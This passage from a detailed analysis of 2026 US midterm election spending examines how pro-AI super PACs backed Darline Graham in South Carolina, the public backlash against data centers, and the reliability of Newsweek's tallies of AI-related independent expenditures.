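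Chris Larsen gave $6 million of the solar group's $6.8 million. His other super PAC, You Can Push Back, had supported Bores in Manhattan in June, when Leading the Future was on the other side. Two months later, Larsen's money and Leading the Future's both helped Graham in South Carolina. The solar group's spending there was about solar power, so it is not evidence of anyone's views on AI.

Norman tried to use this spending against Graham. "This election is not for sale," he said in one ad, and he told a television station that the "Washington swamp" was funding her. Brent Nelsen, a political analyst at Furman University, told Cama that the solar group's attacks could help Norman, who was trying to paint Graham as an unknown at best and a liberal at worst. Graham said she had no control over the super PACs but was "appreciative of all support". Norman also had plenty of money, and put more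 than $1 million of his own into the campaign in the last week.

American Mission probably did not decide the runoff. Even if it had spent its full $1.2 million by 25 August, that would have been only about a fifth of the outside money the table lists for the runoff, and the real share was probably lower. Graham also had a famous name, the president's personal help and the endorsement of Russell Fry, a congressman who had lost in the first round but carried Horry County, a Republican stronghold. She won by only 4.6 points, so the outside money as a whole might have mattered, but there is no good way to separate its effect from Trump's, especially as so many of the ads were about him.

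### What Graham said about AI and data centers

AdImpact found that 59% of the broadcast ads aired for the special primary were about Trump. The other leading themes were immigration, the national debt and inflation. One of the ads, an attack on Fry by Security Is Strength, used AI-generated content.

Data centers became an issue in the debates instead. Fry and Mark Lynch, a businessman who had lost to Lindsey Graham in June, attacked the two front-runners over them. According to *Energy politics prominent in big South Carolina Senate primary* (Portuondo, 2026), they hoped to copy progressives who had used the issue to beat establishment candidates. In a debate on 4 August, Fry claimed that Graham had said the night before that she wanted "unfettered data centers" in South Carolina "without local control, without local buy-in".

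Fry was a rival summarizing Graham's position, so these shouldn't be taken as her words. The States Newsroom report on the 3 August debate doesn't mention data centers. Norman later made a similar charge, which suggests that Graham had said something favorable about data centers, but not that she had rejected local control.

The first AI question in the runoff debate on 18 August was whether the technology was too powerful for companies to regulate themselves, according to the transcript of SCETV's *Special US Senate Runoff Debate Recap* (2026). Norman said "absolutely", although he thought regulation would be difficult. Graham went further, saying AI was "definitely out of control", describing cases of it hacking into businesses, and calling for "some federal bans". She added, "I'm personally very scared of A.I."

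Graham's answer was strange for a candidate whom a pro-AI super PAC was supporting or about to support. She wanted the federal government to take charge, which fit Leading the Future's goal of one national rulebook, but a group that favors light regulation would be unlikely to want bans. Her loyalty to Trump and her good chance of winning probably mattered more to American Mission than anything she said about AI that night.

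A second moderator then asked Graham how she would balance counties' concerns about data centers with the Trump administration's view that the centers were a national security priority in the race with China. Several counties, including Newberry, where the debate took place, had passed or were considering moratoriums because of worries about electricity, water and household bills.

"We have to have data centers because we can't let China win," she replied. She also wanted regulations and environmental protections. Companies would have to build their own power and water supplies or subsidize the utilities so that other customers' rates fell. She said the communities "should decide".

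This support was conditional, and quite far from the position Fry had described. It also left open what would happen if communities used their power to decide and refused. Enough refusals would leave the country without the data centers that Graham said it had to have.

Norman accused her of changing her position, and the audience applauded. He said that he believed in states' rights, that local governments shouldn't "give the farm away" in incentives, and that data center companies should pay their own way. Their positions were similar, since both wanted local communities involved and the companies to cover their costs. The main difference was that Graham said outright that the country needed data centers.

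Given a chance to respond, Graham said, "I just said I'm for data centers," but added that she had also called for communities to be involved. She then changed the subject to a solar factory in Norman's district. Andrews's campaign later quoted her, without the qualification, on a website called Data Center Darline (2026).

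## September and October 2026: data center opposition and the late spending for Graham

When Darline Graham won her runoff on 25 August, she seemed very likely to win the general election in a safely Republican state. By the last week of October, a poll had her tied with her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had made a campaign issue of data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Over the same two months, pro-AI groups spent more and more on ads for Graham.

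### How many people oppose data centers

Gallup first asked about data centers in a poll of 2–18 March 2026. Its report *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, May 2026) found that 48% of people strongly opposed building one in their own area to support AI, 23% somewhat opposed it, 20% somewhat favored it and 7% strongly favored it. In the same poll, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never gone above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

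The table includes results from several later polls, reported in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), YouGov's *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community* (2026) and *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. The table also includes a poll for the news site Heatmap, reported in TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026), and one for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026).

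| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked about | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2–18 March | An AI data center in your area | 71% |
| Annenberg | 16 June–19 July | A data center near your home | 61% |
| Heatmap | Mid-August | A data center near your community | 75% |
| ITIF | Released 26 August | A new data center in your community | 46% |
| YouGov | 28–31 August | A data center in your community | Nearly two-thirds |
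| ABC/Post | Published 21 October | New data centers anywhere in the US | About two-thirds |

The ITIF figure is much lower than the rest, probably because of the answers on offer. Only 26% supported a local data center in that poll, so more than a quarter of people took neither side. In Gallup's poll almost everyone did. Even so, data centers had the least support of the ten kinds of local development that the ITIF poll tested. (The firm that ran it is called Public First and appears to have no connection with the AI-safeguards network.)

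Differences between polls make it risky to read a trend from the table. The Annenberg poll is better for that because it repeated the same question. Opposition to data centers rose 12 points in four months while broader views of AI hardly changed, which suggests that people were objecting to the data centers themselves.

A CNN poll published on 24 September covered AI more generally. International Business Times' *Americans Are Mostly Fearful, Not Excited, By AI Development, New Poll Shows* (2026) reports that nine in ten people were more concerned than excited by AI's rapid development, and that 80% had negative feelings about its pace. Rouhandeh instead reports that over 75% had fears and concerns about AI's growth. The two accounts may draw on different questions.

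Gallup found that majorities in both parties opposed local data centers, although Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be strongly opposed (56% to 39%). Total opposition was 75% in the South, a region much larger than South Carolina. An attack on data centers in the state could therefore appeal to people who normally vote Republican.

There is less evidence that the issue decides votes. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported in September that only 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority, more than double the December figure but far behind the cost of living and jobs. In a poll covered by Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), only 8% of data center opponents knew of one near their home. The same poll found 49% in favor of a temporary ban on new construction and 16% against.

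### The complaints and the case for building

When Gallup asked opponents in April to give their reasons in their own words, half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic, crowding or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share worried about costs, such as higher utility bills or taxpayer money spent on construction.

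The complaint about bills depends on how utilities recover the cost of new power plants and transmission lines. If a large new customer needs them and its rates don't cover the cost, households and small businesses pay part of the difference. In May, Nancy Mace, a Republican congresswoman running for governor, called for a one-year state moratorium on new data centers on these grounds. "South Carolina is not Big Tech's personal power grid," she said in her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Calls For One-Year Moratorium On New Data Centers* (2026). She repeated the call in July, after CNBC ranked the state among the ten best positioned to attract AI data centers, according to her office's *Rep. Nancy Mace Renews Call for One-Year Moratorium* (2026).

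South Carolina still had few data centers compared with the leading states. *Nancy Mace calls for data center construction freeze in South Carolina* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites an estimate of 44, against 398 in Virginia and 296 in Texas. *'Who pays?' Critics push back against data centers in South Carolina* (League of Women Voters) reports that state lawmakers put the number at around 30. Much of the argument was therefore about future data centers, particularly in rural areas. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) cites a Pew analysis showing that 87% of existing US data centers are in urban areas but most planned ones are in rural areas.

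Supporters of data centers mostly cite economic benefits. In Gallup's April survey, 55% of people who favored a local data center mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue. In *Data centers can bring opportunities and revenue to South Carolina*, Andrade (2026), who runs the business group Charleston Digital, pointed to multibillion-dollar investments in the state and to Google's arrival in Berkeley County in 2007. Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, called data centers "job providers" in a post quoted in *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026).

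A big investment doesn't necessarily create many lasting jobs, since much of the money pays for construction and equipment. Tax incentives also reduce the tax revenue a state or county collects, and the Washington Examiner lists them among the things that drew developers to South Carolina. Some governors elsewhere had begun to halt sales tax exemptions for new projects, according to PBS's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms*.

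The national argument for data centers is that the United States needs their computing power to stay ahead of China in AI. The Trump administration treated them as critical to that race and was trying to help companies connect them to power plants and high-voltage lines. But the need for data centers somewhere in the country gives the people of a particular county no reason to want one next door, since they would live with the noise and the power lines while the whole country shared the benefit.

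Javaid (2026), in *Voters are fed up with data centers*, reported in early September that both parties had put millions of dollars into ads attacking data centers. According to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026), a Republican in Wyoming won a House primary after promising to "stop data centers", and the Republican candidate for governor in Wisconsin, a Trump ally, ran ads against his Democratic opponent, "data center David Crowley". Andrews later used the same kind of nickname for Graham.

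### Moratoriums and lawsuits in South Carolina

Thirteen of South Carolina's 46 counties passed data center moratoriums between January and the start of October, six of them in September, and at least two more were considering one (O'Toole, 2026, *AI data center fights spread from counties to campaign trail*). The surge came after Graham had won her nomination, which made it harder for her to drop the issue after the primary.

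These moratoriums are pauses that give a county time to write rules. Chester County's council unanimously approved a six-month moratorium in July, according to WSOC-TV's *Chester County approves 6-month data center moratorium* (2026). Clarendon County also chose six months and included large battery storage sites. Environmental advocates welcomed the pause but wanted the county to close a loophole, according to The Sumter Item's *State advocates welcome new data center moratorium in Clarendon* (2026). A pause can also leave doubt about work already under way. WSOC-TV asked York County to clarify this, according to the station's *How a nine-month data center moratorium in SC impacts projects under construction* (2026).

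Governor Henry McMaster, who had appointed Graham, declined on 23 September to call for a statewide moratorium on data centers (Schechter 2026, *Gov. McMaster declines calling for SC-wide data center moratorium*). He had said that "we can't do without them", but that the state needed to be smart about them.

Some residents went to court, and in Colleton County a settlement stopped a project near Walterboro and protected most of the rural area around it. Mahoney (2026) reported in *Residents Stopped a Data Center* that the developers had turned to this largely Black community after a white community rejected a similar project.

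In Spartanburg, NorthMark Strategies and its subsidiary Valara Holdings were already converting a former Kohler kitchen and bath factory into a $2.8 billion computing center. Residents sued, arguing that the authorities had denied them a meaningful public review. The plans also included a power plant, and in late August state regulators ruled that the project wasn't subject to the rules for public power plants, which left residents with one fewer place to object.

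### "Data Center Darline"

Andrews's campaign put all this on a website, Data Center Darline, in September. The site had clips of Graham in the August debate, coverage of Spartanburg and Colleton County, a claim about tax breaks, and a section on who was spending to elect her.

The claim about outside spending is accurate. The site put a pro-AI super PAC's spending for Graham at over $1.1 million and named Greg Brockman and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as donors. That fits Citation Needed's figure of just under $1.2 million for American Mission. The spending doesn't support calling Graham the donors' "puppet", because it shows only that they wanted her to win and not that she had promised them anything.

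The tax claim is misleading. According to the site, Graham supported a bill that gave "nearly $70 billion" in tax breaks to data centers "as one of her first acts as a Senator". The claim links to coverage of tax breaks from 2025, including an article on what Trump's "big beautiful bill" would do for factories and data centers. Her brother, then a senator, voted for that bill, and Trump signed it on 4 July 2025, a year before she joined the Senate.

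Darline Graham had said that she supported Trump's whole agenda, so it would be fair to ask whether she wanted to keep those tax breaks. If her opponents meant a later bill, they don't name it on the site. They also present higher electricity and water bills as a certain result of the tax breaks, but the effect depends largely on what state regulators let utilities charge, which the tax law doesn't set.

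The site makes a similar exaggeration about Spartanburg. Under the heading "Darline's data centers", it describes a project that private companies were building and state regulators had ruled on. It gives no evidence that she was involved in the construction or the ruling.

A second version of the attack came from Government That Works PAC, which Rouhandeh describes as a dark money group that supported Democratic Senate candidates. Its ad shows portraits of former South Carolina leaders while a narrator asks whether Graham is ready to join them. The narrator then claims that "data centers are bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations".

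Both halves of that sentence are wrong if taken literally. None of the pro-AI money went to her campaign, and she had asked for regulations on data centers in the August debate. A fairer ad would have said that people who wanted more data centers were spending millions to elect a candidate who agreed with them. That would have been less catchy but would still have hurt her in a state where more than a quarter of the counties had put data centers on hold.

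### Building the Future

Build American AI announced its response to the backlash on 31 August, six days after Graham's runoff. In Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, the nonprofit said it had about $50 million in cash and would begin with advertising, research and local organizing in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It also announced a new super PAC, Building the Future, which would support state and federal candidates who agreed with its agenda and oppose those who didn't. South Carolina wasn't among the first three states, and the group said it was focusing for now on issues rather than specific races.

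The group took a conciliatory tone in the announcement, saying new data centers "must benefit communities first". It also praised Texas governor Greg Abbott, who had criticized data centers and required them to pay for their own infrastructure. The group was betting that voters would accept construction if companies covered their costs, paid local taxes and gave communities a choice.

Graham had taken nearly the same position in the runoff debate two weeks earlier, so she fit Building the Future better than she would have fit a group that only wanted less AI regulation.

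Hashim and Irwin reported that the super PAC had spent its first $400,000 on the race by mid-October. On 26 October, The New York Times reported that the data center industry was starting to spend on elections for the first time and that its "first goal" was to elect Graham (quoted in Political Wire, *Darline Graham Gets Help From the Data Center Industry*, 2026). Reporting that day also put the group's ad reservation for her at $1.5 million. A reservation is a booking for airtime that a group can change or cancel. It may include ads the group has already reported to the FEC, so adding it to the $400,000 could count some of the money twice.

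It is less clear that the money came from the data center industry. Moore (2026), in *AI Money Floods State Fights Over Data Centers*, ties Build American AI to Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, who are AI investors and executives. They need data centers, but other companies build and run most of them. The industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, had been working through separate advocacy groups in eight states since 2024. Those groups run ads that promote construction and dispute its opponents' arguments.

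Building the Future's donors would stay unnamed until its December filing at the earliest, and that filing might list only Build American AI, a nonprofit. Leading the Future's known gift to Build American AI was $5 million, a small part of the $50 million the nonprofit said it had.

American Mission was also spending more. The $1.1 million figure on Andrews's website dates from about 28 September. PaidForPolitics counts $2.3 million for Graham through 11 November, excluding Building the Future. If the website was up to date, about half of the $2.3 million was spent in the last five weeks of the campaign.

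### A tied race, and an exception to the rule

A Times/Siena poll published on 28 October showed Graham and Andrews tied at 48%. Rouhandeh saw the late spending as a sign that the industry was "desperate to maintain allies" and considered the attacks on data centers a likely reason the race was close.

The poll alone can't show that. Andrews also campaigned on the cost of living, healthcare and ending a war, and polls showed Republicans struggling in other deep red states. Graham had been a senator for only three months and had nearly lost her party's nomination. Data centers probably contributed to her difficulties, especially because ads about them were also about household bills. The state was still divided over them after Andrews won on 3 November, according to WSOC-TV's *Data center debate continues following Andrews’ victory in South Carolina* (2026).

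The effort for Graham was unusual for AI money that fall. Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of direct spending by the AI super PACs, counting both Leading the Future and the Public First network, had gone to contested general election races. If the other 95% was the $50.7 million the two networks put into the primaries, the 5% comes to about $2.7 million. It would be more if they also spent a lot on safe seats in the fall. The $4.5 million that Newsweek counted for Graham may therefore be more than both networks spent on all contested general election races.

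The two numbers are hard to compare directly. Some of the money for Graham went to the runoff, and some ratings may not list the race as contested because it began as safe. The comparison also depends heavily on whether a count includes Building the Future, which spent on this race while other groups held back.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told Sledge that AI companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". On this view, the networks stayed out of close races because their support had become a liability. This explanation has some merit. Leading the Future had $31 million ready in the summer, so a lack of cash doesn't explain why it spent so little in the fall.

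But the network had preferred cheap primaries in safe seats from the start, when data centers were a smaller issue. The 5% figure is also low partly because the two sides had spent so much on Alex Bores's primary. The network could have ended up with a similar figure by following its original plan, even if voters had supported data centers.

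## 30 October 2026: what Newsweek counted and found

Newsweek published its count of pro-AI spending four days before the election. Rouhandeh put independent expenditures for the whole campaign at over $29 million, of which $18.5 million went to supporting Republicans and $11 million to supporting Democrats. On those figures, the Republican share was 63%. The $4.5 million spent for Darline Graham was more than three times the amount spent for any other candidate and almost a quarter of the Republican total.

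The count covers direct spending on candidates and leaves out 501(c)(4) nonprofits. Rouhandeh therefore thought the $29 million was probably just "the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but there is no public total of the nonprofits' spending to check it against.

Newsweek also counted $21 million from groups it calls AI skeptics. They spent $11 million supporting candidates and nearly $10 million opposing others. Of the opposition money, they spent $9 million against Republicans and less than $1 million against Democrats.

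The skeptics spent the most against Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio. Husted had welcomed data centers as the state's lieutenant governor from 2019 to 2025, though as senator he sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act, a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centers need. His opponent was Sherrod Brown, the Democrat whom Fairshake had helped defeat in 2024.

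"Skeptics" must include groups outside the Public First network. PaidForPolitics finds that the network's super PACs spent only $1.4 million against candidates, and Guardrails Alliance had spent another $1.2 million by mid-October. Most of the nearly $10 million therefore came from other groups, which Rouhandeh doesn't list.

The $21 million is also far less than the total spent on attacking the industry. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), published the day after the election, reports that Democratic-aligned campaigns and outside groups spent $140 million on advertising against data centers.

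### The AI Policy Scores

Rouhandeh compared the spending with Newsweek's AI Policy Scorecard, published on 30 September, which rates members of Congress from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster). The ratings draw on votes, sponsored bills and public statements, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026), a news summary. They cover five categories: safety, jobs and the economy, regulation, national security, and data centers. The scorecard reportedly covers 537 members, two more than the number of voting seats in Congress, so it presumably includes some non-voting delegates from places such as Washington, D.C.

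On data centers, Republicans in Congress average 3.64, which Newsweek labels "Lean Booster", and Democrats average 1.97, or "Lean Skeptic". The parties are much closer in the other four categories. On national security, which includes competition with China, Republicans average 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, which is higher than the Republican average on data centers. National security was also the biggest driver of support for a rapid AI buildout, according to *Newsweek Reports on AI Scorecard, FlyDubai Diversion and Delayed Tennessee Execution* (2026).

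These averages give a pro-data-center group a reason to prefer Republicans. A group that wants a single national rulebook has much less reason to, since the parties' average scores on regulation were close. The averages cover only politicians. Voters mostly opposed local data centers, whichever party they supported.

Newsweek gave Graham no score. Rouhandeh explained that Graham hadn't been in Congress long enough to build a real record, having served only 11 weeks when the scorecard came out. Newsweek could have rated her on her statements alone, but those were mixed. In the runoff debate on 18 August, she called for federal bans on some AI but also said the country needed data centers.

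The scores can't explain much of the other spending either, because most of the Republicans American Mission supported in the primaries had never served in Congress and so had no scores.

Newsweek also used the labels loosely near the middle of the scale. Rouhandeh called Husted's 3.2 a "mixed record" on data centers and said Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat with an overall score of 3.4, leaned booster. Five days later, Newsweek's follow-up listed Husted among the defeated boosters. It also said that two of the five Republican senators who lost, "or 60 percent", had booster scores. Two of five is 40 percent, and the figure reaches 60 only if Graham, who had no score, counts as a third booster.

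### Which filings the $4.5 million needs

Rouhandeh attributes the $4.5 million figure for Graham to "recent Q3" filings with the FEC. Third-quarter reports cover spending only through 30 September, and most of this money appears to have been spent later.

As of 8 October, Citation Needed put American Mission's spending at just under $1.2 million, in line with the figure on Andrews's Data Center Darline site. Building the Future seems to have started spending only in October. The third-quarter reports can therefore account for about $1.2 million of the $4.5 million total, and the remaining $3.3 million must come from other filings.

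For the first half of October, Newsweek had the 48-hour notices and any pre-general reports. After that, it had only the 24-hour notices, and the regular reports filed later can show large sums. Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent $170.7 million between 15 October and 23 November, more than a third of its total for the year, according to the *FEC FORM 3X* (2026) it filed on 3 December.

A notice is enough to count the spending, though. American Mission's notice of 10 June lists payments of $101,980 and $118,636 for Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, and a running total of $220,617. Anyone adding up the notices has to use either the individual payments or the latest running total, because using both would count the same money twice.

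At least $1.2 million of the money for Graham probably dates from the second half of October. On 19 October, Erfan (2026), in *Darline Graham Gets $6.6 MILLION From Outside Groups in Campaign Bailout*, relayed an analysis by The Post and Courier, a South Carolina newspaper, which found that all outside groups had spent $2.1 million on ads supporting Graham since early September. Even if American Mission had spent all $1.2 million of its money before early September, pro-AI support could have reached only $3.3 million of the eventual $4.5 million by the time of the analysis. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to Graham, but the figures come from the newspaper.

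The same article contains two other sums of $4.5 million. Outside groups had spent about that much attacking Andrews, and Security Is Strength PAC had raised just over that much in the third quarter. Since Newsweek cited third-quarter filings, it may have picked up the wrong number.

Newsweek's count almost certainly included spending by Building the Future. PaidForPolitics, which leaves that group out, counts $2.3 million in pro-AI support for Graham and $16.3 million for Republicans overall. Newsweek's figures, $4.5 million and $18.5 million, are each $2.2 million higher. The simplest explanation is that Newsweek added about $2.2 million that Building the Future had spent on Graham. That roughly fits the group's earlier spending and ad reservation, which came to at most $1.9 million. The match is imperfect, because the PaidForPolitics tally runs 12 days longer.

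Rouhandeh most likely used up-to-date FEC spending data but attributed it to the latest quarterly reports. The mistake doesn't change the amount, but it makes the spending look as if it went to a strong favorite over the summer, when most of it was spent in October on a candidate in trouble.

### Why Graham drew so much

The later dates support Rouhandeh's explanation that the industry was trying to keep its allies as the public turned against it. Rouhandeh did not consider Graham an outstanding champion of AI. The Trump administration had staked its economic program on AI, which tied Republicans in Congress to the issue. Many of them were now backing away from data centers, while Graham still supported them.

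This explains Building the Future's spending well, but American Mission's first $1.2 million less well, because the group committed at least part of that money in August, when Graham's main obstacle was another Republican.

There is also little evidence for the broader claim that the industry had begun "a late sprint to save its allies in Congress". Rouhandeh names no other candidate who got a surge of late pro-AI money. A day earlier, Sledge had reported nearly the opposite, that AI super PACs had cut back sharply after the primaries. Both accounts can be true if the late spending was mostly for one senator.

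Rouhandeh quotes Graham as saying "We need to build data centers" in an August debate. She doesn't say those words in the transcript of the 18 August debate, so the quotation could be a paraphrase or come from one of the earlier debates. Either way, it leaves out the conditions she attached on 18 August.

### Errors in the analysis

Two of the errors are slips that affect nothing else. Rouhandeh calls Graham's opponent Amy Andrews instead of Annie Andrews, and places Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, in California.

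Rouhandeh also wrongly states that Torres was the only Democrat with more than $1 million in pro-AI support. PaidForPolitics lists three more: Jesse Jackson Jr. with $1.4 million, and Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams with $1.1 million each. Torres was the only one of the four serving in Congress, so Rouhandeh may have considered only Democrats who had a score.

Newsweek's total must still include the money for the other three, because without it pro-AI support for Democrats would be about $8 million, not $11 million. The claim that Graham got over three times as much as anyone else also fits Jackson's $1.4 million. The error therefore doesn't affect the party split.

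Newsweek's figures on both sides omit Alex Bores, who lost the June primary in Manhattan and attracted more AI money than any other candidate. The table compares Newsweek's totals with the PaidForPolitics tally of FEC filings, first with Bores and then without him.

| Spending | Newsweek, 30 October | FEC tally to 11 November | Same tally without Bores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI, on Republicans | $18.5 million | $16.3 million | $16.3 million |
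| Pro-AI, on Democrats | $11 million | $19.7 million | $11.5 million |
| Pro-AI, total | Over $29 million | $36.0 million | $27.9 million |
| Skeptics or safeguards groups, for candidates | $11 million | $25.3 million | $10.3 million |
| Skeptics or safeguards groups, against candidates | Nearly $10 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |

Newsweek's figures for pro-AI spending on Democrats and for the skeptics' support spending are close to the tally only when Bores is left out. The Public First network spent $15.0 million supporting Bores, more than the $11 million Newsweek found for all the skeptics' preferred candidates combined. Rouhandeh also names Foushee and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican, as the only candidates with over $1 million in support from skeptic groups, which can't be right if the Public First network counts as a skeptic group.

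Rouhandeh doesn't explain the omission. Newsweek might have counted only candidates who were still running in November, but that would have removed Jackson as well and left about $10 million for Democrats. It might instead have counted only support spending on the pro-AI side, which fits the numbers. But the article presents the $29 million as the total of pro-AI independent expenditures, which should include the $8.2 million spent against Bores.

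Newsweek's figures show pro-AI groups outspending skeptics by $29 million to $21 million. Adding back the missing Bores money brings the totals to about $38 million and $36 million, so the two sides were nearly even.

It also limits what Newsweek can claim about the parties and about Graham. Pro-AI groups spent more supporting Republicans than supporting Democrats, and more supporting Graham than any other candidate. But they spent almost twice as much opposing Bores as supporting Graham. If money spent against a Democrat counts as money spent "on Democrats", the Democratic total is about $19 million, slightly more than the Republican total.

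## How large the Republican lean is, and what explains it

Republican races accounted for between 45% and 65% of pro-AI spending on congressional candidates in 2026, depending on how the spending is counted. Newsweek's figures put the share at 63%. The 63% figure is a reasonable estimate of how pro-AI groups divided their support between the parties, but it leaves out their most expensive single effort, the campaign against Alex Bores in Manhattan.

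### The recount

The table begins with Newsweek's totals, followed by figures from PaidForPolitics, whose tally of FEC filings runs to 11 November. That tally omits Building the Future, the pro-data-center super PAC, so three rows add the $2.51 million that Transformer had recorded for it by 1 December, all supporting Darline Graham. The last two rows come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an undated page of White's tracker that already includes Building the Future.

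"Support" means money spent for candidates. "All spending" also includes the $8.2 million that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent against Bores.

| Count | Date of data | Republican | Democratic | Republican share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsweek | 30 October | $18.5 million | $11.0 million | 63% |
| Newsweek, without Graham | 30 October | $14.0 million | $11.0 million | 56% |
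| PaidForPolitics, all spending | 11 November | $16.3 million | $19.7 million | 45% |
| PaidForPolitics, support | 11 November | $16.3 million | $11.5 million | 59% |
| Support, plus Building the Future | 11 November and 1 December | $18.8 million | $11.5 million | 62% |
| The same, without Graham | 11 November and 1 December | $14.0 million | $11.5 million | 55% |
| All spending, plus Building the Future | 11 November and 1 December | $18.8 million | $19.7 million | 49% |
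| Citation Needed, support | Undated, early November or later | $18.8 million | $10.3 million | 65% |
| Citation Needed, all spending | Undated, early November or later | $18.8 million | $18.5 million | 50% |

The $4.5 million spent for Graham is 60% of the $7.5 million gap between the parties in Newsweek's count. Without it, the Republican share drops to 56%, the same share Citation Needed reported on 9 July, before she was a candidate. An earlier version of the Citation Needed page gives 57%. Spending leaned slightly but steadily Republican from the spring onward, and the money for Graham roughly doubled that lean.

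The money spent against Bores changes the Republican share even more than the money spent for Graham does. In the PaidForPolitics figures, including it lowers that share from 59% to 45%. Citation Needed's *Spending by AI PACs* points out that money spent against a Democrat doesn't always help a Republican, because in a primary it may help another Democrat. The Manhattan seat was so safe for Democrats that only another Democrat could realistically benefit. The $8.2 million therefore didn't help Republicans, but it would be odd to call it money for Democrats. Spending in support of candidates is the better guide to which party's candidates the groups wanted in Congress.

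Those rows still differ by a few points, partly because PaidForPolitics puts Think Big's spending at $19.7 million and Citation Needed puts it at $18.5 million. The two trackers' figures match for Bores and for the four Democrats with the most support, so the difference must come from candidates further down the list.

Both trackers' totals may also be too high. Transformer's log of filings shows two identical payments of $555,568 for Jesse Jackson Jr. and another two for Melissa Bean, all dated 13 February. If each pair is one payment, the trackers overstate support for Democrats by $1.1 million, and the Republican share should be about two points higher. But Think Big could have bought two sets of ads at the same price.

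Apart from Graham, the biggest sums were split almost evenly between the parties. The next 20 candidates on PaidForPolitics' list of those with pro-AI support are 11 Republicans, backed by a total of $8.1 million, and nine Democrats, backed by $8.2 million. The rest of the Republican lead comes from the 29 candidates below them, among whom Republicans had about $5.9 million in support and Democrats about $3.3 million.

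### Six totals for Graham

Published totals for pro-AI support of Darline Graham range from $1.2 million to $5.2 million, mostly because they have different dates and only some include Building the Future.

| Total | Tally | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,194,965 | Citation Needed | 8 October | American Mission only |
| $4.5 million | Rouhandeh | 30 October | Both super PACs |
| Nearly $4.1 million | White | 4 November | Both super PACs, probably with older data |
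| $4,801,981 | Sataua | 4 November | Both super PACs |
| $2.3 million | PaidForPolitics | 11 November | American Mission only |
| $5.2 million | Citation Needed | Undated | Both super PACs, probably with money for Lindsey Graham |

According to the two super PACs' FEC filings, American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, spent $2.3 million supporting Graham, and Building the Future spent $2.51 million, for a total of $4.8 million. That matches Sataua's figure, which came from White's tracker the day after the election.

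Newsweek's total for Graham is about $300,000 lower because it was published four days before the vote. Its total for all Republicans is also about $300,000 below the final $18.8 million, so, allowing for rounding, nearly all the pro-AI money spent supporting Republicans in those last days was for Graham.

The $4.1 million reported in White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, is more likely a total from late October, before the last notices came in, than a figure that leaves out the first round of the primary. A late October total would fit between the $1.2 million of 8 October and Newsweek's $4.5 million. White describes the money as backing Graham through her runoff and the general election, which could exclude the first round, but neither AI super PAC appears to have spent anything on her before that vote.

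The $5.2 million figure almost certainly combines spending for Lindsey Graham and his sister, Darline. American Mission had spent $374,286 supporting Lindsey for the same seat, and adding that to $4,801,981 gives $5.18 million. The money for Lindsey should count toward the Republican total but not toward Darline's.

Anyone checking these numbers on the FEC's *GRAHAM, DARLINE* page could easily undercount. The page's outside-spending totals come from regular reports and exclude the 24- and 48-hour notices, which meant that late in the campaign they left out most of the money.

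The same page lists Graham's campaign as raising $1.9 million and spending $1.3 million, although those figures may not cover the last weeks. The two super PACs' $4.8 million is about two and a half times that fundraising total.

### Money outside the tallies

With Building the Future included, PaidForPolitics' support figures give Republicans a lead of $7.3 million. Another $7.3 million would erase that lead if it went to Democrats, or raise the Republican share from 62% to 69% if it went to Republicans. The tallies leave out some sums that are much larger than that.

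Nonprofit spending is the biggest unknown. Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, had about $50 million in August, more than the $37.3 million the whole network spent on federal candidates. Much of the $50 million probably had nothing to do with congressional races. Axios reported that the group would expand its data center campaign as state legislatures drafted bills for their 2027 sessions.

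If Build American AI also paid for issue ads about candidates for Congress, those ads could have shifted the partisan split either way. They more likely leaned Republican, since the super PAC the group launched supported only a Republican.

Innovation Council Action, the nonprofit that planned to grade lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda, would very likely favor Republicans too. But Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending directly on federal elections or giving to federal PACs by June. Its visible work consisted mainly of YouTube videos and social media posts. The promised $100 million will not change the partisan split unless it is spent.

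According to White, Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent just over $1 million supporting Mike Rogers in Michigan, $810,000 supporting Susan Collins in Maine and $171,000 supporting Ashley Hinson in Iowa, all Republicans running for the Senate. The group also bought an ad in Kansas that promoted AI but warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit". Counting the group as pro-AI would add about $2 million to the Republican total and roughly two percentage points to the Republican share.

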